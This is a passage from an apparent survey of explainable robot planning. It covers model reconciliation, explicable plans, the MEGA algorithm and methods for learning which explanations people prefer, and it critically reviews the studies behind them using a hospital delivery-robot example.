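The difference in workload between the learned order and the other two was statistically significant. The evidence on correct routes is weaker. Chance could easily explain the learned order's lead over the random one (p ≈ 0.25 by an exact test on these counts). Its lead over the order by distance is harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.02 by the same test), but only 12 people were given the order by distance.

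The groups are uneven partly because the researchers discarded 76 of 163 responses, which came from people who failed a check question or took more than four minutes. If a bad order slowed people down, the time limit would have excluded some of the people most harmed by that order, so the true benefit of the learned order could be larger than the table shows.

Zakershahrak and colleagues also conclude that listeners revise their expected plan during an explanation rather than only at the end. Their evidence is that the weights were large for two of the three measures of plan change (0.44 for actions and 0.46 for edits, against 0.04 for cost). These weights come from people who gave explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about people who receive them. The paper also defines the score as an effort to minimise but later treats it as a reward to maximise, so it is unclear whether a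 large weight means that people avoided changes of plan or sought them. A plot of one test scenario gives better support. The amount of change varied smoothly from fact to fact under the learned order but swung up and down under the other two.

The method plans content and order together but leaves the channel and the timing fixed. It also predicts how the listener's model will change but doesn't check the prediction. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) adds this check. Its program explains the board game Quarto and continually updates its estimates of the listener's expertise, mental load, attentiveness, willingness to speak up and understanding of each fact. An "mm-hm" raises the estimated understanding of the latest fact, and a confused question lowers it. After each piece of feedback, the program builds a new Markov decision process from its current estimates and uses it to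 choose the next move. This puts into practice the loop from reception to generation that Anjomshoae and colleagues called for.

So far, the program has been tested only with simulated listeners. It developed distinct strategies for five simulated listeners, including some whose behaviour changed partway through. This shows that the program adapts, but not that it would help people understand the game better.

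### The case for separate stages

Separate stages have advantages. An engineer can replace the speech system without touching the planner, or use the same speech system in another robot. When an explanation fails, the engineer can more easily tell whether the reason or the wording was wrong. With a complete set of reasons, a robot can also answer questions that nobody foresaw. If the hospital robot computed only a short warning for the nurse, it could not later tell an investigator how it had estimated its travel times.

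Adapting explanations may not be worth the added complexity, either. *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023) points to ambiguous results from studies that compared adaptive explanations with fixed ones.

Most of these advantages depend on keeping the reasons separate from their delivery in the software, but the agent can still consider delivery before it finishes its explanation. Robrecht and colleagues' program has separate modules for knowledge, the listener, decisions and wording, and only the knowledge is specific to Quarto. Matarese's (2023) thesis on explainable robots, *XAI in HRI*, also separates generating an explanation from presenting it, but lets the robot's shared history with the listener influence generation. In the generation phase, the robot searches for causes, sets them in context and then filters them.

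The agent can also compromise here by drawing several deliveries from the single record of reasons that helps an auditor. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tried something close to this with a robot that helps a person inspect trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. For each of 18 runs, the robot recorded the time taken, the number of inspections and how often it was unsure. Logical rules compared the runs and labelled a run typical if each of its values fell within the narrowest range that held about 68% of the runs. A fixed algorithm then wrote comparisons of all 153 pairs of runs at three levels of detail.

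These comparisons contained only facts from the record, but they were hard to use. The most detailed ones averaged 1,789 words, or about 12 minutes of speech. When a language model rewrote them without any change to the record, the average fell to 132 words, or less than a minute of speech. In a further test, also with the record unchanged, asking for something shorter cut the average from 121 words to 61.

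It is less certain that the shorter versions stayed faithful to the originals. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues compared each version with its original by measuring their shared vocabulary, which averaged between 0.71 and 0.87 out of 1. This measure counts words but ignores their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" would score the same as "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X". Checking each statement in the new text against an entry in the record would be a stricter test. In one case, the rewritten text was 941 words long and harder to read than the original. The researchers acknowledge that a study with users would give a fuller picture.

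Even the 61-word version takes 24 seconds to hear, which is far too long for the nurse. Shortening a finished text still leaves delivery to be considered after the content is written. To help her, the robot's planner would have to take the junction into account, select the one relevant entry from the record and have the warning ready before she got there. The technician could read the rest of the record that evening.

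How the robot will deliver its explanations also affects what it has to record. If it discards its time estimate for the short corridor once it has chosen a route, it can't tell the ward manager how much time she would save by moving the beds, whatever wording or channel it uses.

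## How can an agent explain with the listener's beliefs in mind?

A hospital robot's route can seem odd to a person watching because her picture of the building differs from the one in the robot's planner. In *model reconciliation*, the robot explains the route by correcting her picture just enough for the route to make sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* as an alternative to "soliloquy", where an agent justifies a plan from its own model and assumes that this helps the listener too. That assumption may hold for the technician who maintains the robot, but probably not for a visitor.

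### Two models of one task

A planner works from a *planning model*, M = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, with four parts:

- *F*, the facts that can be true or false, such as "the lift works";
- *A*, the actions, each with a cost, preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can take it) and effects (facts it makes true or false);
- *I*, the facts that are true at the start;
- *G*, the goal.

The cost of a plan π, written C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in M, and infinite if it doesn't. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M, and a plan with that cost is *optimal* in M.

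Model reconciliation uses the robot's own model, Mᴿ, and its estimate of the listener's mental model, Mᴴ. Mᴴ covers what the listener believes the robot can do, not what she could do in its place. A supervisor who can squeeze between parked beds may know that the robot can't. For this reason, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* warns that a robot can't in general learn Mᴴ by watching people's own behavior.

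Let π be the robot's optimal plan. If π costs more in Mᴴ than the best plan there, the listener can think of something better and has a reason to ask why. An *explanation*, E, is a set of corrections to Mᴴ, each of which brings one statement into line with Mᴿ. After hearing it, she has the model Mᴴ + E. In the 2017 paper, E counts as an explanation if it narrows the gap between the cost of π and the cost of the best plan in her model. It is *complete* if it closes the gap:

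C(π, Mᴴ + E) = C*(Mᴴ + E).

Every correction must agree with Mᴿ, the agent's own model, so the agent says only what that model contains. Without this restriction, an agent could use the same two models to deceive.

### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor is following the hospital robot on a map. The robot takes an 8-minute detour, and she knows how long the detour takes. She thinks the corridor would take 5 minutes and the lift 7, but clutter has increased the corridor time to 12 minutes and the lift is broken. She also thinks the battery is full, but it is at 60%, which is plenty for any route.

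| What the robot corrects | Corridor | Lift | Detour | Best route in her model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 7 | 8 | Corridor |
| The corridor | 12 | 7 | 8 | Lift |
| The lift | 5 | unusable | 8 | Corridor |
| The corridor and the lift | 12 | unusable | 8 | Detour |

One correction is too few. If she hears only about the corridor, the gap falls from 3 to 1, but she will wonder why the robot didn't take the lift. If she hears only about the lift, she still expects the corridor. The two corrections together make the detour the best route. Mentioning the battery as well would be a third correction that changes nothing in the table. (A changed cost counts as one correction here. Strictly, it removes one statement from her model and adds another.)

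The smallest complete explanation is the *minimally complete explanation*. Here it is "The corridor is cluttered and the lift is broken."

Chakraborti and colleagues compare this with two lists that are easier to compute. One contains every difference between the models, including the one about the battery. The other contains only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. In this example, the second list would be empty because the supervisor is wrong only about the alternatives to the detour.

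The explanation can be shorter if the supervisor asks a narrower question. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, separate "Why this plan?", which compares the plan with every alternative, from "Why not that one?", which compares it with only one. If she asks "Why not the corridor?", the agent only has to tell her the corridor's true cost, 12, which is more than the chosen plan's 8. She can ask about the lift separately.

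*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead treats a question such as "Why not the corridor?" as a constraint to add to the planning problem. The planner can then find the best plan that uses the corridor and report its cost of 12. This requires no estimate of her beliefs, but the comparison alone doesn't tell her what is wrong with the corridor.

### Explanations that later facts can undo

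A complete explanation can stop working when the listener learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues show this with the Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so to move a block, the robot picks it up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down.

Suppose the listener thinks the robot can drive in any posture. Tucking the arm then looks like wasted effort, and telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify it. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, and doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, she will think the plan is missing a step.

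An explanation is *monotonic* if it is complete and stays complete no matter which of the remaining differences the listener learns about. The smallest such explanation is the *minimally monotonic explanation*. For the Fetch, it consists of two corrections, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso. The single correction given earlier isn't one of them. In the hospital example, the corrections about the corridor and the lift are already monotonic, because news about the battery can't make another route better.

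Monotonic explanations matter most for people who work with a robot for a long time and hear many explanations. The shorter kind is enough for a visitor who will never see the robot again.

### Searching for the corrections

With n differences between the models, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of corrections, or eight in the hospital example. To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from Mᴴ and uses A*, a standard search method, to try sets of corrections from smallest to largest, beginning with none. It stops when the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model. Among sets of the same size, it first tries corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the listener would currently expect, so it would try the corridor before the battery.

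The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from Mᴿ and puts the listener's mistakes back in, looking for the largest set that still leaves the agent's plan the best one. The explanation corrects the remaining mistakes. In the hospital example, putting back the mistake about the battery doesn't change the best route. Putting back the mistake about the corridor makes the corridor the best route, so the program can skip every larger set that includes it. In four test problems about stacking blocks, each with ten differences between the models, this shortcut reduced the number of models to check from 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

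How much a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the task. In the block-stacking problems, correcting two or three of the ten differences was enough for a complete explanation. In the Mars rover problems, correcting one or two of ten was enough, but the delivery problems required correcting at least four of the five.

The search can also be very slow because it has to solve a new planning problem for each model it checks. On one block-stacking problem it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. Chakraborti and colleagues tried replacing the check for optimality with quicker tests, such as whether every action in the plan contributes something. On two of the delivery problems this cut the time by more than half, but the search returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five, so a listener could still have thought of a better plan.

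### Acting as expected

The robot could also do what the supervisor expects and say nothing. An *explicable plan* works in Mᴿ, though it may not be optimal there, and is optimal or nearly so in Mᴴ. In the example, the explicable plan is to take the corridor. This route would look normal on her map, at least until she noticed that the trip was taking 12 minutes.

MEGA (Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm) chooses between acting as expected and explaining. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, designed it to choose the plan and the corrections together. The plan has to work in Mᴿ and be optimal in the listener's corrected model. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, MEGA minimises

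|E| + α × (C(π, Mᴿ) − C*(Mᴿ)),

which is the number of corrections plus a weight, α, times the extra cost of the plan. The supervisor's case has two serious candidates:

| Choice | Corrections | Extra cost | Total if α = 1 | Total if α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, with an explanation | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Corridor, in silence | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With a weight of 1, the robot takes the detour and explains it, but with a weight of 0.25 it takes the corridor without explaining. The two choices tie at 0.5.

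With a weight of zero, MEGA searches only for the plan that needs the fewest corrections, but even that plan may need some. If the supervisor had expected the robot to use the broken lift, the robot would have had to correct her. This happened in a demonstration with a rescue robot, whose human commander expected it to take a path that was no longer passable. At a low weight, the robot cleared rubble from another route and gave one correction, while at a higher weight it took a better route through a collapsed wall and gave three.

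With a high enough weight, MEGA returns the optimal plan that needs the smallest explanation, along with that explanation. The 2017 method for model reconciliation takes the plan as given, so it can miss an equally good plan that is easier to explain. MEGA also needs only one search per problem, even if the designer wants to try many weights.

To avoid having to explain itself, a robot may need to choose a much less efficient plan. In the rescue maps that the researchers used with human participants, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 on average and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one correction. Fully explicable plans needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, nearly three times that of the optimal plans.

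MEGA's explanations must always leave the listener with no better plan in mind. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes a looser version that can leave the listener somewhat puzzled. It adds up the cost of the plan, the cost of the explanation and a penalty for how far the plan still seems from the best one. Suppose each correction adds 1 and each minute of remaining gap adds 0.75. The total for taking the detour and mentioning only the corridor is then 8 + 1 + 0.75 = 9.75. This is lower than the totals for giving both corrections (10), taking the detour in silence (10.25) and taking the corridor in silence (12).

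Another option is to change the surroundings. The same book describes a robot waiter that takes a roundabout path because tables block the direct one. A planning program could place barriers to make the blockage obvious to customers. It weighed the cost of the barriers against the customers' surprise, which in its model faded with repetition. It placed no barriers for a single serving, but when the robot might serve each of two booths up to ten times, it placed barriers that made the path look fully sensible. An "out of order" sign on the hospital lift would likewise show everyone who walks past that the lift isn't working.

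### How people used the corrections

In a second paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested model reconciliation on people. In the study's scenario, a rescue robot and a human commander had different maps of a damaged building.

In the first experiment, 22 students played the robot. For each of 12 plans, they saw the true map and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the teammate's map to show that the plan was correct and optimal. The 12 students who had no further instructions mostly marked every difference between the maps, although the researchers had predicted that they would leave out irrelevant ones. The researchers told the other ten to use as little information as necessary, and these students mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find the minimal set of corrections,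 but they seem to look for it only when they have a reason to be brief.

Before the experiment, the researchers showed all participants how to mark corrections on a map, so the results can't show that people would explain this way unprompted. More participants thought corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient. Some added written comparisons of the routes' costs. A few explanations left out facts the teammate could infer from watching the robot succeed, since someone who sees a robot come out of a corridor knows that the corridor is passable.

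In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or merely workable on each of 12 maps. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and gave up 5 to get an explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible. Each explanation listed either every difference, only the differences that concerned actions in the plan, or a minimal set of differences.

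The great majority of people who asked for an explanation gave the right answer, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. This supports the idea that people can use corrections to judge a plan. It is weaker evidence for tailoring, because the paper reports no test of whether minimal explanations led to better answers than the full list. The explanations were also all map corrections, so the experiment didn't test them against another kind, such as a comparison of costs.

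The theory did less well at predicting when people would want an explanation. It implies that they should ask exactly when the plan looks suboptimal on their own map. They asked about 60% of the time when it did and about a third of the time when it didn't. The second figure may partly reflect the game's scoring, since giving up 5 points for an explanation could avoid a large loss. Chakraborti and colleagues also found that participants seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other, and suggest learning the weight α for each person.

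### When the agent doesn't know the listener's model

All the methods so far assume that the robot's estimate of the listener's model is exactly right. A real robot is usually unsure of parts of it. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* handles this uncertainty by marking some statements as possible and giving each a probability.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the supervisor has already heard about the lift. An explanation that mentions only the corridor then has a 0.7 probability of being complete, which is called its *robustness*. An explanation that mentions both the corridor and the lift has a robustness of 1. It is a *conformant explanation*, meaning that it works for every model the supervisor might have.

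With k uncertain statements there are 2ᵏ possible models, but the program has to check only two. In the most permissive model, every uncertain detail makes the task easier, and in the strictest, every uncertain detail makes it harder. If the robot's plan is optimal in the permissive model and still works in the strict one, it is optimal in all of them, because any plan that works in another model also works in the permissive one at the same cost, and no plan there costs less than the robot's.

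A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. A *conditional explanation* avoids this by asking questions first. This helps little with a single fact, since asking "Did you know that the lift is broken?" already tells the person that it is. But the robot can sometimes learn from one answer that the plan is optimal in every model the person might still have, and then it can stop.

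The book also describes two approaches for a robot that has no detailed estimate at all:

- *Learn from other people's reactions.* The robot collects judgements of which steps in a plan make sense to people after they have heard various facts, and trains a model to predict them. It then looks for the cheapest set of facts after which every step should make sense. This depends on the new listener being similar to the people in the data.
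- *Assume a simplified model.* The robot treats the listener's model as a version of its own with some facts missing. When she asks why it didn't do something else, it adds the fewest facts that show the alternative would fail. If she holds false beliefs instead of merely lacking facts, she may also need to ask about particular steps.

Recent work uses language models to get at the listener's beliefs through what she says. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built such a system for a wheelchair with a robot arm, designed for people with severe motor impairments. Their robot keeps no model of the user. When she asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", she reveals that she thinks there is a cup and that the robot can grasp it. A language model picks out the object and the action and compares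 them with the robot's records in four steps:

1. Does the robot know this kind of object?
2. Is the action in fact available now?
3. Has the robot located such an object in the room?
4. Is some unmet precondition blocking the action, or has the robot never learned it?

The explanation comes from the first mismatch, unless the second check finds that the action is available, in which case the robot says so.

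The researchers tested parts of the system three times on each of 40 recorded or constructed situations. It explained missing objects correctly every time and unmet preconditions 79% of the time. A language model that had the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse, so the system's answers relied on more than common sense. The scores average the judgments of one researcher and the same language model that wrote the answers, though the two nearly always agreed. The paper shows that the system can find the right mismatch, but it has no user study yet to show that explaining the mismatch helps users.

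### Different words and imperfect planners

Corrections also have to be in words the listener understands. Many of the errors in Besch and colleagues' test arose because the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A small dictionary of odd terms raised accuracy on unmet preconditions from 79% to 92%. A dictionary can explain a strangely named symbol, but it can't help a robot whose learned internal representation has no counterpart in ordinary language. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests that such a robot should learn to translate its representation into terms it shares with its users.

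The definition of a complete explanation also assumes that the listener can work out the best plan in her corrected model. She can do this easily when there are only three routes, but expecting it in a large building is unrealistic. The people who asked for explanations of plans that were optimal on their own maps may not have been sure that the plans were optimal.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2017 that future versions of their method could allow for nearly optimal plans. The lift would save only a minute, so if the supervisor doesn't mind that difference, she will accept the detour after hearing only about the corridor. The robot can also break the problem into smaller parts, or show her a specific alternative and how long it would take. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* says researchers are still far from an accurate model of how people reason about plans.

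Some robots can't always plan optimally either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with tasks that mix discrete choices with continuous change, such as a battery that drains as the robot moves. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The paper questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

The number of corrections is only a rough measure of quality, too. A plan may have several minimal explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. The search can account for this by weighting each correction, if someone knows what the weights should be. The search also treats the corrections as a set with no order, a gap that Zakershahrak and colleagues' progressive explanations fill.

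### When the robot is wrong

In model reconciliation as first proposed, all corrections go from the robot to the person. Suppose a porter cleared the corridor ten minutes ago and the supervisor saw it happen, so her cost of 5 is right and the robot's cost of 12 is out of date. A robot that only explains would try to replace her true belief with its false one, and its explanation would still count as complete.

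In Besch and colleagues' system, the user can correct the robot's beliefs. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system updates the robot's record. This works for facts about the present scene, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or a new skill usually takes an expert.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as a two-way exchange in which neither side starts with complete information. The person and the robot each have a plan and a prediction of the other's plan, and the aim is to find explanations that bring the predictions close to the actual plans. A conversation starts when the person interrupts or when the robot sees her do something it didn't predict. A language model then judges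 which of them is missing a fact. If it is the robot, the program updates the robot's planning model and the robot says what has changed. If it is the person, the robot tells her the fact, and she repeats it so that the robot can check that she understood.

Moorman and colleagues propose to test this by having people and a robot prepare a dinner party together, each knowing things the other doesn't. They would count how many facts the person and the robot still differ on as the conversation goes on. Both sides' information would be incomplete but correct, so the experiment wouldn't cover the supervisor's case, where the robot has to give up something it already believes.

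## How can an agent learn which explanations a person prefers?

An agent can use model reconciliation to work out that a supervisor needs to hear about the cluttered corridor, but not whether she wants one sentence or ten, the whole route or just the next turn, grid references or ward names. A colleague with the same false belief may want it corrected differently, so the agent also has to learn each person's preferences.

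A *preference*, in this research, is a tendency to choose or approve of one explanation over another. (Whether people do better with the explanations they prefer is a separate question.)

### Four settings

Boggess, Chen and Feng (2020), in *Towards Personalized Explanation of Robot Path Planning via User Feedback*, break a preference into four settings, ρ = (ob, lo, sp, co):

- *Objective (ob):* what the robot should aim for when it plans, such as the shortest or the safest route.
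- *Locality (lo):* which part of the route to explain.
- *Specificity (sp):* whether to cover every step or only the important places.
- *Corpus (co):* which vocabulary to use, such as grid squares or landmarks.

The program plans a route that meets the objective. It then goes through the steps of the route, picks out the ones that the locality and specificity settings call for, and describes each with a sentence template and the chosen vocabulary. If the hospital robot used this method, it could describe the same detour in two ways:

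| | Technician | Ward manager |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fastest route | Fastest route |
| Locality | From the lifts to the ward | Whole route |
| Specificity | Every step | Landmarks only |
| Corpus | Grid squares | Place names |
| Result | "The robot moves north in grid 17. The robot moves north in grid 12. The robot moves east in grid 7. The robot moves north in grid 8. The robot stops in grid 3." | "The robot takes the main corridor at the pharmacy. The robot takes the main corridor at the lifts. The robot stops at the ward." |

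Neither description gives a reason for the detour. Users can ask why the robot does something at a particular point, but the answer is always that the action is part of the best plan for the objective and that a different action can't guarantee it. That answer wouldn't tell the ward manager about the beds.

Users give feedback by changing their settings. If the ward manager changes anything except the objective, the program checks that she wants a new description of the same route and then writes one. If she changes the objective, say from the fastest route to the safest, it checks that she intended the change and then plans a new route. So only three of the four settings are about the explanation. The program stores what she enters and doesn't infer any preferences itself.

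In an online study, 88 people chose their settings from menus and then saw nine examples on grid maps. Each example came with a personalised explanation and a basic one, and people rated both from 1 to 5. They found the personalised explanations more satisfying (p = 0.012) but felt they understood both kinds about equally well. At the end, 92% said they preferred the personalised kind overall, although they had picked it only 57% of the time in the individual examples.

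Personalisation may not account for all of this, since people may simply have liked getting a reason. The sample basic explanation says only that the robot is moving north towards the destination, while the sample personalised one adds that the move leads to the shortest route.

They also agreed a good deal about the settings. Of the 88, 77 wanted directions such as left and right rather than landmarks, 69 wanted all the information and 67 wanted the whole route, so at least 37 people chose all three. They were more divided on the objective, with 45 choosing the shortest path, 27 the safest and 16 a mixture. Boggess and colleagues take the choices as confirmation that preferences are diverse, but the choices for the three settings that shape the explanation also fit the idea of a good default.

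Fifty-three people changed their settings at least once, making 178 changes in all, which is the strongest evidence against a fixed default. Their preferences may have varied from map to map, or they may have found out what they wanted only after seeing what a setting produced. Either way, a single questionnaire at the start would have missed these changes.

### Learning how much detail to give

A listener may want the details of one fact and only the gist of another, so *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020) lets the level of detail vary within an explanation. It reuses the earthquake-damaged office building from the work on progressive explanations. The robot can explain at the *intent level* ("The power is out") or at the *action level* ("The lock on this door has switched on", "The lift is out of service"). An intent-level message, called an *option*, can cover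 several related facts. The designers grouped ten possible changes to the building into five options, which reduces the number of combinations from 2¹⁰ (1,024) to 2⁵ (32).

The program takes as input the robot's model, the listener's model, the options and examples of how people explained. It learns a score, Q(s, o), for giving option o when the listener's model is in state s. The learning rule is called SARSA, after the sequence it uses (state, action, reward, state, action):

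Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γQ(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

Here r is the reward for the option, s′ is the listener's model after hearing it and o′ is the next option. The learning rate, α, sets how far each update moves the score, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an option has a score of 0.2 and brings no immediate reward, but leads to a state where the next option scores 0.8. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2) = 0.46. Updates like this spread credit for reaching a goal back to the messages that led there.

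To explain a plan, the program gives the listener the option with the highest score, updates its copy of her model, and repeats until the plan she would expect matches the robot's. It gives the details of an option only if the general message isn't enough.

The researchers recruited 68 people online to play the person trapped in the building and used 54 of the responses. After each explanation, participants predicted the robot's next action and said whether the robot was behaving as they expected. Three of the 36 actions were genuinely questionable. People who heard the hierarchical explanations questioned 3.2 actions on average, compared with 7.2 for progressive explanations and 4.7 for a method that spreads the explanation over the plan. They also reported a lower workload. The hierarchical method used 4.3 messages on average, while the other two used about nine.

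These results suggest that grouping facts helps people follow a plan, but they are weaker evidence that the program learned what people prefer. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report that the program matched 51 of 54 responses (94.4%) and treat this as a match with people's preferences, but in their results table they label the same figure the accuracy of the plan. The program also learned one policy for everybody. It took 25 seconds on average to compute an explanation, which would be too slow for the nurse at the junction.

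Another way to set the level of detail is to keep track of what each person has already heard. The system in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* keeps a list for each user of the facts in its past explanations to her. Before it explains something new, it looks for related facts on the list and estimates the probability that she still remembers each one as

P = e^(−λt),

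where t is the time since she heard it and λ is a rate of forgetting. If λ were 0.05 a day, the probability would be 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days. The more she is likely to remember, the shorter the explanation, down to a single sentence.

In simulated conversations, the best version shortened explanations of familiar topics by 39% after a week and 26% after a month. It shortened explanations of new topics by only 3% and 4%, which is appropriate because the user had no relevant knowledge. But it retrieved only about half of the relevant facts. It also assumes that the user learned whatever the robot told her, because its list of what she knows comes from the robot's explanations, not her replies.

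### Preferences as probabilities

An agent is usually unsure what a person prefers. Halilovic, Krivic and Canal (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation*, represent each preference as a probability. They use four variables with two values each: format (text or picture), detail (rich or poor), length (short or long) and scope (local or global). In their example, a library visitor prefers text with probability 0.6, poor detail with 0.7, long explanations with 0.8 and global ones with 0.9.

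The planner treats explaining as an action, like moving or fetching. It searches for a sequence of actions with a high reward, which depends on completing the task and on how well the explanation fits the visitor's preferences. In the resulting plan, a robot librarian fetches a book, brings it to the visitor late and explains itself with a picture, in little detail, at length and with a global scope.

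The picture is a strange choice for someone who probably prefers text, but it can occur because the simulation draws the visitor's wishes at random from the probabilities at every step, so the less likely wish sometimes comes up. Halilovic and colleagues defend the randomness as realistic, since preferences change and robots make mistakes. But their published code draws the wish for text and the wish for a picture separately, so the visitor will want both on 24% of steps (0.6 × 0.4) and neither on another 24%. Length and detail are also drawn independently, so the robot can end up talking at length with little detail.

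The researchers ran no user study, set the probabilities by hand and left learning from feedback to future work. Their method can plan around a person's preferences, but something else has to estimate those preferences first.

### Adaptive prompts for language models

COMPASS, the system that Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, describe, estimates acceptance probabilities from feedback and has a language model write the explanations. It explains plans for teams of robots and people, such as who does the plumbing and the electrical work on a building site. Its prompt has slots for the level of detail (two options), the tone (two) and the format (three). To fill them, COMPASS uses

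- the user's profile, which is AI expert, domain expert (finance or administration) or non-expert;
- how often people with that profile have accepted and rejected explanations written with each option;
- a prediction of the user's current attention and understanding.

It estimates the probability that a person with a given profile will accept an option as

r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2).

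With no feedback, r is one half. The option's value is 5 + 15κr^0.88, where κ is 1 if the option suits the user's state of mind, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it doesn't. Because of the exponent, the same increase in r adds slightly more value to an unpopular option than to a popular one. COMPASS can't observe the user's state of mind directly, so it solves a partially observable Markov decision process, which weights the option's value in each possible state by the probability of that state.

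In a demonstration, an AI expert at first gets detailed, technical paragraphs. Other AI experts then reject many paragraphs, so the counts go from 29 accepted and 8 rejected to 34 accepted and 57 rejected. The estimate, r, falls from 0.77 to 0.38, and the value of a paragraph to a user it suits falls from about 17 to about 11. COMPASS then switches to a step-by-step list. After a long working day, when predicted attention is lower, it switches again to a few bullet points.

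The user study tested only whether people like the settings they ask for. Each of the 32 participants read an explanation with the settings for their profile, then chose the detail, tone and format for a second one. The study did not test learning from accumulated feedback or predicting attention. (COMPASS assumes that someone else supplies the attention predictor.) Across two case studies, one on construction and one on agriculture, ratings of the detail, tone and format rose 85 times, stayed the same 54 times and fell 53 times, so more than a quarter fell even though participants had picked the settings themselves. The comparison is loose because the first questionnaire asked whether each feature was appropriate and the second asked whether it was "better".

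One reason may be that the settings changed the text too little. In the construction case, 12 of the 19 people who got a "detailed" explanation described it as a summary. Vázquez and colleagues also asked five computer scientists to read explanations written for all three profiles and guess the intended reader. They guessed correctly for only 49.8% of the construction explanations and 62.4% of the agricultural ones, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise in both cases, with 37% and 23% correct, perhaps because they kept technical terms such as "Pareto optimality".

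The guessing test was harsh because it included every combination of settings, even a formal, technical tone for a non-expert. COMPASS would avoid many of these combinations. Still, the result suggests that telling a language model who the reader is may not change the text enough. This matters because non-experts probably have the most to gain from adaptation.

COMPASS chooses its settings before it writes, whereas *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) proposes explanations that change while people read them. In one example, a journalist wants to explain a finding that coffee may lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. The general public would start with what the finding means for coffee drinkers, health professionals with the size of the effect, and researchers with the method. The program would keep updating a model of each reader, based on what they ask and how far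 they follow up, and use it to decide whether to elaborate, simplify, show evidence or summarize. A reader who asked what insulin does might get an animation built around an analogy.

The journalist would still decide what the explanation is for, and the program should steer readers back if they wander off the subject. The paper envisions future systems and doesn't report a test of one. Liu and colleagues doubt that the memory features of current chatbots are good enough, because they may not separate what a user knows from what she has misunderstood.

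### Asking, inferring and assigning a profile

An agent can ask people what they want, infer it from their behaviour or assign them a profile and use what suits that group.

| Method | Effort for the listener | Main source of error | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | High if the questions are frequent | People may not know what they want until they see it, and answers go out of date | Stated settings |
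| Inferring | Low | The same reaction can have several causes | Past behaviour, and sometimes data from sensors |
| Assigning a profile | Very low | The profile is wrong, or the person is unusual for it | A role or type, plus data on other people |

Asking people what they prefer is efficient if they can state their preferences. The menus in Boggess and colleagues' study allow 48 combinations, and a user can specify one of them with four choices. A yes-or-no reaction to an explanation carries much less information, so singling out one combination would take at least six reactions, and many more if they are inconsistent. This is a good reason for COMPASS to pool its counts across everyone with the same profile.

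People can choose between two finished explanations instead of describing what they want. *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such choices to adapt explanations of how a program classifies lung X-rays. A doctor may understand clinical markers, while a patient needs something more accessible. The method needs only comparisons between pairs of explanations, not a separate model of the listener. People don't have to know what a setting will produce, but they have to read two explanations to give one answer.

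Liu and colleagues point out that asking readers direct questions to test their understanding can also disrupt the explanation, while their behaviour may offer too few clues for reliable inference. For example, a visitor who walks off after the robot's first sentence may have understood it, lost interest or reached his ward.

An agent can combine inference with profiles. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) builds on the kind of model reconciliation that learns from other people's reactions. Its program sorts observers into user types by grouping those who need similar sets of messages to make sense of a robot's actions. The types differ in what people believe about the robot, but the same approach could work for types that differ in preference.

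The robot doesn't ask a new user for her type, because she may not know it. It starts with a probability for each type and revises these after every reaction:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × probability of the reaction for that type.

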